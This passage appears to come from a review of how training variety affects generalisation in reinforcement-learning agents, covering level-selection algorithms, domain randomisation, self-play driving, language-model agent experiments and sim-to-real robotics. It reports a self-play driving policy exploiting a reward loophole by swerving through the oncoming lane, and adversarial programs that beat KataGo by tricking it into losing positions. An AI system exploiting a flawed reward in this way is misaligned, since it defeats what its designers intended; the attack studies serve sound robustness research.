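A high score on new levels is good evidence that an agent has not merely memorised its training levels. Since the training and test levels come from the same generator, the average score is also a precise estimate of how the agent will do on other levels from that generator. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over 10,000 episodes, so a measured success rate of 98 per cent is within about 0.3 percentage points of the true rate.

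The same test cannot detect whether an agent relies on something that all the generator's levels share, such as the artwork or the coin's position at the far right of every CoinRun level. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work by Justesen and colleagues, which found that agents' performance on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose an agent fails on one level in 100,000. A test of 10,000 levels has about a 10 per cent chance of including a level on which it fails. Such rare failures may not matter in a video game, but they matter a great deal if the agent will be used billions of times, or if an opponent can look for the levels that cause them.

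### Algorithms that choose the levels

When a generator draws levels at random, an agent may spend much of its training on levels it has already mastered. Several algorithms instead choose levels with high estimated regret, an approach based on the minimax regret theorem. They differ in how they estimate regret and in where their levels come from.

PAIRED, the earliest of these algorithms, trains two agents together with a generator that builds levels for both to play. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes the difference between the agents' scores as an estimate of the main agent's regret, and the generator receives this difference as its reward. It gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail, and a large reward for a level that only the second agent can solve. As the main agent catches up, the generator has to find other levels that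 that agent cannot solve. The estimate is too low when the second agent also plays badly. For example, it is zero if both agents fail on a hard but solvable level.

Prioritised level replay does not train a generator. It works in these steps:

1. A program makes random levels, and the agent plays them.
2. The algorithm gives each level a score that estimates the agent's regret, and stores the levels with high scores.
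3. The agent trains on stored levels. The algorithm favours those with high scores and those the agent has not played for a while, whose scores may be out of date.

In the robust version, the agent learns only from the stored levels and plays the random ones just to score them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels and scores the edited levels. Difficult levels can therefore develop gradually from easier ones.

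One common score, known as MaxMC, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever got on the level, $V(o_t)$ is its own estimate of value from what it can see at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose that reaching the goal earns one point. The agent always solves level A, but it sees only part of the maze and estimates its chances at 0.6, so level A scores 0.4. It solves level B half the time and estimates this correctly, so level B scores 0.5. Level C is solvable, but the agent has never solved it and puts its chances at 0.3, so level C scores −0.3. The true regrets are 0, 0.5 and 1. The score puts the level with the most to teach last, and ranks a mastered level almost as high as one the agent is still learning.

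In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that this happens in practice. They collected 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots navigate around obstacles using laser range readings, and compared each level's score with how often a trained agent solved it. MaxMC correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, so it favoured levels the agent could already solve rather than picking out those it solved only sometimes. The other common score, which averages how far results exceeded the agent's estimates, was only a little better.

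With four robots in each level, prioritised level replay and ACCEL did no better than plain domain randomisation. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates. However, when Rutherford and colleagues gave an algorithm the agent's true failure rate and only levels they knew to be solvable, it did well. Choosing levels by regret therefore seems sound in theory, but the estimates of regret are poor.

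Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, uses the agent's success rate instead of estimating regret. It runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels, measures its success rate $p$ on each, and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest $p(1-p)$, which peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are random. The algorithm then collects a new set.

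To compare training methods, Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent ten times on each of 10,000 new, solvable levels, then retested it on the levels where it had done worst, because some of the bad results would have been bad luck. An agent that always solves 99 per cent of levels and never solves the rest would average 99 per cent but score zero on its worst 1 per cent. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the other methods, both in single-robot JaxNav and in two sets of grid games. In Minigrid, one of those sets, most methods had tied on the hand-designed levels that researchers usually use for testing.

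Sampling for Learnability overlooks levels the agent never solves, because $p(1-p)$ is zero for them. It therefore lacks the minimax regret guarantee. It also needs simulation that takes little compute and tasks with a clear success or failure.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) return to the estimate of regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They agree that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a new estimate and a generator that gets feedback more often while it builds a level. Together, these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments. Plain randomisation remains a sensible baseline for any such method, because it is simple and several more elaborate algorithms have failed to beat it.

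### How widely to randomise

An engineer who varies physical parameters such as mass and friction also has to decide how far to vary them. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested this on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or spinning an object with a finger. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of its environment and plans with it), each without randomisation and with four ranges of different widths. The ranges below are multiples of each parameter's normal value.

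| Width | Mass | Damping | Actuator strength | Friction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

Hamed and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, in two sets of 15 environments. The first set stayed within the narrow ranges, while in the second every parameter was outside its narrow range but inside its broad one.

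Randomisation could help all three algorithms, and none consistently benefited more than the others. The best width of randomisation varied by task and algorithm. In the first set of environments, narrow randomisation often worked better than no randomisation, but widening it further could undo the gain. In the second set, broad and extensive training included all the test conditions but did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training. On the finger-spinning task, narrow training did well with all three algorithms even though every test environment was outside its range.

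Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between coverage and effective learning. Wider ranges include more of the conditions the agent may meet, but they make the task harder and leave less practice in any one region. Their ranges imply that, if the five parameters vary independently, all five fall within the narrow ranges in 2.7 per cent of broad training episodes and 0.16 per cent of extensive ones. The second set of test conditions makes up about 0.2 per cent of extensive training. The theoretical guarantee of Chen and colleagues also weakens as the ranges widen, for a similar reason.

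Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of several training runs for each case, so some of the differences between widths could be luck. The spread they report shows how much one policy's results vary across environments, not how much they would vary between training runs. They report no simple rule for choosing a width, so an engineer would have to try several.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) report in *GzDRL* that varying a simulator's physical parameters within a narrow range produced a large gain in performance. They used Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, to train agents to balance an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the mass, inertia and motor response times rescaled every ten episodes by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised dynamics, the fixed-parameter policy had an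 average score of 440 and the randomised one 643, a gain of 46 per cent.

With so many test episodes, chance variation between episodes cannot explain a difference of 203 points, but the difference may not come from robustness to the changed dynamics either. The fixed-parameter policy averaged 428 during training, so its score did not fall when the dynamics varied, although training scores can be lower because the agent is still learning and exploring. The randomised policy may have been better at the task in general. Testing both policies with the original parameters would have helped to settle this, but Haridevan and colleagues report no such test. The test also used the same ±10 per cent variation as the training, so it does not show how either policy would perform under larger shifts.

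### Driving among copies of oneself

Other agents are another source of variety. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents or fellow road users improve as it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in the Gigaflow simulator.

The simulator had only eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, but randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored them. Up to 150 road users shared a map. The same network controlled all of them, from lorries to pedestrians, but each had its own size, handling and reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's reward weights or destination, so each had to cope with whatever the others did.

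The researchers then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialist systems on all three. On Waymax, which recreates recorded traffic from American cities, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than a score on new levels from the training generator, because the roads and the behaviour of other drivers came from elsewhere. The policy also averaged over three million kilometres between incidents in Gigaflow, but every other driver there was a copy of the same policy with cautious settings.

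In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, all the agents succeeded reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of driving in training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise reports that policies that drive from camera images kept improving with more experience. Gigaflow's benchmark results do not show how much of its success came from randomisation and how much from self-play or scale.

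Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on the main test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had at most 630 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500. They had also not trained on CARLA's maps, whereas Gigaflow had used variants of them.

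Randomisation was nevertheless essential to what Sisask and colleagues did achieve. During training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that the agent could not see. Without this, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, where vehicles respond to commands in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress. A small variation in training therefore helped the agents handle a kind of change they had not practised, an effect the Gazebo experiment could not test.

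Varied training did not help with a badly specified reward. The training simulator penalised vehicles for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16 per cent of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the policy drove around the line in the oncoming lane. They had varied the vehicles, friction, traffic and reward weights, but every episode had the same loophole.

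Self-play also doesn't expose a policy to drivers who behave unlike its copies. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one at a stop line on a side road. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. This works when the same policy controls both vehicles, but a human driver would expect the vehicle on the side road to give way. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as effective but alien and incompatible with people.

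### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human at the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Those games included an enormous variety of positions, but they were all between strong and similar players.

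*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the attacking program. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring. KataGo is pursuing the right goal, but makes moves that drastically lower its chance of winning in a kind of position that it seldom met in training.

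KataGo's developers responded by varying its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website accompanying the research, a network from May 2023, even without searching ahead, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games.

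But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the repaired networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* *Beyond the Board* summarises their work and gives some further results. KataGo's search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before a move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins (%) |
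|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023, with added positions | Original | No search | 6 |
| May 2023, with added positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023, with added positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023, with added positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024, with further positions | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56 |

The rows use different attackers, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent does not mean that the newer network was weaker. The repair made attacks harder, but it protected KataGo mainly against the versions of the attack it had trained against. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a person would hardly distinguish. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at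 512 visits.

They then tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

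Changing the network did not solve the problem either. Go programs normally use convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, and this might explain why they misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) combines both designs in a network that was harder to attack, though Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

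This result weakens the case for varied training. The researchers knew the weakness, could generate as many examples as their computing power allowed, and started from a program with superhuman ability, but the defence still did not generalise to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues still hope that training on a much larger and more diverse set of attacks could work, because defending against any one attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

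The latest published win rates appear to be against the May 2024 network. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, claimed that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim but gives no win rates.

In conventional play, KataGo still appears stronger than the best humans. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

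## Experiments on the decisions of language-model agents

People usually give a language-model agent its goal in words, such as earning the most points or recommending the flight a customer would like best. This leaves little doubt about the goal, so researchers can often compare the agent's choice with the best one available. Experiments that make this comparison have found several distinct faults, which training has only partly corrected.

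### Greedy exploration

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from 2024, on a text version of the multi-armed bandit problem. The model is given a row of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Trying a new button may waste a press, but a model that never tries a button cannot find out whether it is the best one. A standard rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as that button is pressed, and always presses the button with the highest score. It tries every button once first, because an untried button's bonus is unlimited.

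The models explored far less than this. With ten buttons, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) tried 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion version tried 40 per cent. When they did not reason in words before each press, all three tried only about 25 per cent. They did nearly all their exploring in the first ten presses and then stayed with the best button they had found. When one button appeared many times in its history, the smallest model pressed that button again 96 per cent of the time, even if it gave poor rewards.

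The largest model often worked out the right move and then made a different one. Schmied and colleagues told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.) By the researchers' definitions, these two choices differ only when the right button is untried. The typical error was therefore to calculate that an untried button was worth pressing and then press one already tried.

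The researchers then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on a pool of 512 bandit problems, and both lost less reward afterwards. The 2-billion model's coverage of the ten buttons fell at first but ended 12 points higher than it began. When the history contained few repetitions, the model copied the most common button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70, but it still copied often after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training also narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, the 87 and 21 per cent figures come from the 27-billion model, which they did not train.

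More direct measures did better than training on payouts alone. Having the agent press every button once at the start produced the largest improvement and brought the 27-billion model close to UCB. A bonus of one point for each untried button, given during training, raised coverage from 50 to 70 per cent. Unlike an entropy bonus, which rewards any randomness, this bonus rewards only presses that bring new information. Training the 2-billion model to imitate 32,000 recorded runs of UCB also brought its results close to UCB's. The models apparently chose well once they had enough information, and their main weakness was collecting it.

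### Learning what a user wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn from evidence that arrives piece by piece. The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences, and the model is not told which.

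The best way to use this evidence is Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta\mid c)\propto P(c\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a set of preferences and $c$ is the user's choice. The simulated users always choose the flight that suits them best, so applying the rule amounts to elimination. All 624 sets start out equally likely. If 200 of them fit the first choice, the other 424 drop to zero and each of the 200 rises from 1/624 to 1/200. A program that updates its beliefs this way recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five.

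Most language models hardly improved between the first round and the last. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51 per cent. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did best, reaching 58 per cent. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39 to 47 per cent. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three smaller models. One version learned from examples that always recommended the flight the user actually preferred. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Neither set of examples included hotels or shopping. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations by the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

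| Training | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five | Hotels, after five | Web shopping, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

The other two models also learned better from the program's guesses than from the correct answers. In the early rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, so a model trained on correct answers has to fit many recommendations that the evidence does not support, whereas the program's guesses always follow from the evidence.

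With 500 human users, again only the trained models improved from round to round. All the models and the Bayesian program were less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models still began well, probably because most people like cheap flights and a model can guess that without learning anything about the individual.

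Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal workings of the same Gemma models. The version trained on the program's guesses made the program's choice 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more reasonable, in that when it was wrong, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the other version.

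The researchers trained simple linear readers, called probes, on the networks' internal signals to find out what the models had learned about the user. They then calculated which flight each model should recommend, given the beliefs the probes had found. The version trained on the program's guesses recommended about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other version's signals held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Transplanting beliefs from the first version into the second improved the second's recommendations, but not to the first's level.

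This method trains an agent to copy one that is already rational, so it is neither regularisation nor training in varied environments. It depends on a task simple enough for a program to calculate the rational answer. Such a program would be hard to write for web shopping, so the transfer from flights to shopping is the most useful of these results.

### Penalties for inconsistent choices

Andrews proposes three penalties, one for incoherent probabilities and two that apply to spending and investments. For each, developers would give the model invented choice problems, calculate how inconsistent its responses are with one another, and add the result to the training loss.

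The version for probabilities generalises the earlier rain example. Suppose the model gives events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The penalty is

$$L(p)=\max_{b}\,\min_{\omega}\,\sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)-p_i\big),\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1,$$

where $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on event $i$ (negative for a bet against it), $\omega$ is a possible outcome, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it does not. The formula looks for the set of bets whose worst result is most profitable. A computer can solve it quickly by linear programming, a standard method of optimisation.

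For spending, suppose a model has $10 for apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so each choice implies a preference for the basket it bought, and the two choices contradict each other. No objective on which more food is better can explain both. The contradiction disappears if the model is treated as having only $8 to spend, 20 per cent less, so the penalty is 0.2.

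The investment version gives the model a budget to divide among claims, sold at varying prices, that each pay out in one state of the world. The penalty is zero if a single set of probabilities and a single attitude to risk explain all the purchases. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising any difference in the answers, which would combine the regulariser with a form of varied training.

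Andrews trained no model with these penalties, so nobody yet knows how much they would help. The closest result from actual training comes from an earlier paper, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, in which Betz and Richardson (2023) found that further training on self-generated texts gradually made the beliefs of small T5 language models more coherent. There may also be little to correct in simple cases. Andrews cites an experiment by Y. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and would have scored an average spending penalty below 0.003. Andrews expects problems with more goods and more budgets to expose more contradictions.

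A model can score zero on all three penalties and still choose badly, like the agent that consistently walks off the cliff. A forecaster that gives rain a 50 per cent chance every day has a penalty of zero in any climate, as does a shopper that spends every budget on apples for a customer who wanted bread. Training on such a penalty alone might make a model less responsive, since ignoring the question is an easy way to be consistent. It could also help a model with a bad objective pursue that objective more efficiently. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

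### Agents that call faulty tools

Many language-model agents work by calling tools, which are programs that do things like look up a flight or add a calendar entry. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 tool-calling tasks, first in their original form and then with 22 kinds of disturbance. They based most of these on faults that developers had reported in real agent software. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public.

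| What the disturbance changes | Kinds | Example | Typical fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 4 | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 |
| Tools on offer | 6 | A second tool with the same name but different inputs | 10–20 |
| Information for choosing a tool | 6 | An expensive tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 |
| What happens when a tool runs | 6 | A timeout or a rejected login | About 30 |

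The average effect of disturbed text was small, but typing errors alone had a larger effect, lowering some models' scores by more than ten points. In the third group, requests were typically for the cheapest or fastest option, and the models tended to rely on a tool's name even when its description contradicted it.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, got 71 per cent of the undisturbed tasks right at 8 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 32 billion. With runtime errors, the smaller version fell to 42 per cent and the larger to 38. A small fall, like a small generalisation gap, can also be misleading if the model did poorly to begin with. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama lost the least to runtime errors, 17 points, but it had started at only 52 per cent.

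Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation. They took an existing recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 kinds of disturbance that do not involve running a tool. In a second version, they left about half of the examples clean. They kept the recipe's other settings.

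| Accuracy | Clean examples | Half disturbed | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed tasks | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.643 |
| All disturbed tasks | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.463 |
| **Fall caused by disturbances to:** | | | |
| Text | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| Tools on offer | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Information for choosing | 0.450 | 0.364 | 0.331 |
| Running tools | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Accuracy on disturbed tasks rose by six points, with no measurable loss on clean ones. This put the 3-billion-parameter model level with a 14-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, which scored 0.470. Training did not reduce errors caused by extra tools, most of which shared a name with the right one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model is too small to handle these tools. Their results are consistent with this, since larger models handled them better in all four model families compared by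 size.

They also report a dose response, in which more disturbance in training leads to smaller falls. This holds for the information used to choose a tool, but not for disturbed text, where the half-disturbed version did worst, or for runtime errors, where half the dose worked as well as the full one.

The improvement on runtime errors is the most surprising result, because the training contained no such errors. It still removed about 27 per cent of the fall in performance that they caused. In this test, the model's first call returns an error message, and only its next response counts. Across 1,194 trials (six kinds of error on 199 tasks), failures fell from 808 to 702. The model gave up without calling again in about 240 trials, down from 380, but made wrong calls in about 462, up from 428. Its rate of calling again rose more, from 68 to 80 per cent of trials, than its accuracy on those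 calls, which rose from 47 to 52 per cent.

The scoring also rewards retrying. A model gets full marks for repeating the right call after any of the six errors, including a message that its login details are invalid or have expired. An agent that stopped and asked the user for new details would score zero. Outside the benchmark, retrying can do harm, for example by repeating a payment that went through but whose confirmation timed out. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from a habit of retrying that would not always help in real use.

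Zhou and colleagues measured transfer more directly. They trained a model on disturbances to text and to the available tools, then tested it on misleading information about tools. Accuracy was 23.0 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent after training without disturbances. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3 per cent. Training only on the other disturbances thus produced a little over a third of the gain achieved by including misleading information. Similarly, KataGo's repairs worked best against the attacks it had trained on.

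### Does it help to add environments?

Other researchers vary the tasks themselves instead of disturbing a fixed set. For *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 520 small programs that each generate endless picture puzzles of one type, such as reading a chart or folding a cube, and check the answers exactly. Each program has ten levels of difficulty and moves up as the model improves. After three models were trained on the puzzles by reinforcement learning, their average scores on ten outside benchmarks rose from 52.6 to 55.2, 40.9 to 43.4 and 63.4 to 66.5 per cent. The benchmarks test question answering, so the gains show transfer to unfamiliar problems but not better decisions over a series of actions.

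Yang and colleagues also trained the first model on one category of puzzle at a time. The 144 diagram programs alone raised its average to 54.6 and gave about three-quarters of the improvement from all 520 programs. The skills practised mattered more than how the pictures looked. Training on mathematical puzzles raised the maze score by 20 points, and training on spatial puzzles, which include pathfinding, raised it by 16.7. The maze scores are all consistent with a test of only 30 mazes, so this difference could be a single maze.

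*EnvHarness*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), modifies existing environments to target an agent's weaknesses. A program monitors the agent, diagnoses its mistakes, changes the environment and checks that the new version is difficult but solvable. In a household simulator called ALFWorld, for example, the agent may have to put a clean mug on a desk. The program can hide the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it, or cut off most of the room's description. The original environment still determines whether the agent has succeeded, so the program cannot introduce a faulty reward.

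In most of the experiments, software extracted written advice from the models' attempts in the modified environments, and the models, themselves unchanged, used this advice on new tasks. On unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, success was 70.4 per cent with this advice and 61.4 per cent with advice from the original environments. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, success was 47.7 per cent without advice. Advice from 300 environments raised it most, to 54.8 per cent, when the environments were modified for the agent, compared with 52.1 per cent for the originals and 50.4 per cent for environments generated by another system.

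The results were weaker when Huang and colleagues trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning. Training in the modified environments instead of the original ones raised success on familiar types of ALFWorld task from 81.4 to 87.9 per cent, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 66.0 to 67.4. Success on unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task fell from 89.6 to 88.8 per cent. That drop is small enough to be chance, but these results show no sign that the modified environments helped the trained model with unfamiliar tasks.

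*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers who add tasks or environments often keep the same harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its memory. An agent trained this way gets no practice with other harnesses, just as an agent trained on one cliff grid with varying slip rates gets no practice reaching a goal in a new place.

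### Keeping the skills a model already has

Training for a new skill can damage old ones, and a KL penalty towards the starting model is a common safeguard. (Developers also use it to limit the exploitation of a flawed reward.) For a single choice, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The penalty preserves the original proportions of actions with equal rewards. It also holds back skills that the starting model rarely shows. Suppose a model picks an unfamiliar button 1 per cent of the time, and doing so is worth 0.1 points more than picking the familiar one. Even perfect training raises that rate to only 2.7 per cent with $\beta=0.1$, compared with 99.6 per cent with $\beta=0.01$.

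The penalty is also limited as a safeguard because it is calculated only in situations that come up during training. If a model is trained only on bandit problems, the penalty does not increase when its French gets worse. The penalty protects its French only indirectly, because smaller changes in its answers to bandit problems may mean smaller changes to the network as a whole.

The experiments on language-model agents do not settle whether to keep or drop the penalty, because none of the reported comparisons varies it. Schmied and colleagues used a penalty, Yang and colleagues used a weak one with a strength of 0.005, and Zhou and colleagues kept the original recipe's setting. The experiments do show that skills can disappear. One example is the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models after a runtime error.

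| 3-billion Qwen model | Undisturbed tasks (%) | After a runtime error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Imitation almost eliminated the model's ability to recover from an error, although its accuracy on undisturbed tasks barely changed. Reinforcement learning on clean examples may also have reduced that ability slightly, but a difference of five points on 199 tasks could be chance. If the loss is real, more than half of the nine-point gain from disturbed examples restored ability the model had before its tool training.

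Yang and colleagues found a milder case, even though they trained with a weak KL penalty. On PuzzleVQA, a test of abstract visual patterns, the starting model scored 72.4 per cent. All five versions trained on a single category of puzzle scored lower, between 69.9 and 71.9, including the one trained on patterns and logic. The version trained on all the categories scored 73.3. The differences are small, but they suggest that a broad mixture of tasks can preserve skills that a weak penalty does not.

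## Robots trained in simulation and used in the world

In most experiments on games and language models, researchers choose how deployment will differ from training. But when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot, the motors, sensors and ground differ from their simulated versions in ways the engineers only partly know. The review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* says that at best the robot succeeds less often or moves less accurately, and that more often the policy doesn't work on the robot at all. Agents can also learn to exploit errors in a simulator's physics, which doesn't help them in the real world.

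Physical trials are the most direct test of varied training, but they are slow and can break the robot, so researchers run few of them. If a robot succeeds in eight trials out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

### From random pictures to random physics

In an early success, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Their simulator drew crude, unrealistic scenes with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions, and included up to ten other objects. They reasoned that if the scenes varied enough, a real photograph would be one more variation.

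The network located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated images. A robot that combined it with standard motion-planning software picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in very cluttered scenes. With a can of food among other groceries, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. The network only found the object and did not choose the robot's movements, so these trials do not show that a learned policy transfers from simulation to the real world.

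Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time, keeping the number of training images the same. When the training scenes contained no other objects, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the camera's position made the network slightly less accurate, and leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the variety itself helped, and some kinds helped much more than others.

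Peng and colleagues extended the method to the simulator's physics in 2018. They varied mass, friction, damping and delay while training a simulated robot arm to push objects, and the policy then worked on the real arm without further training, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works.

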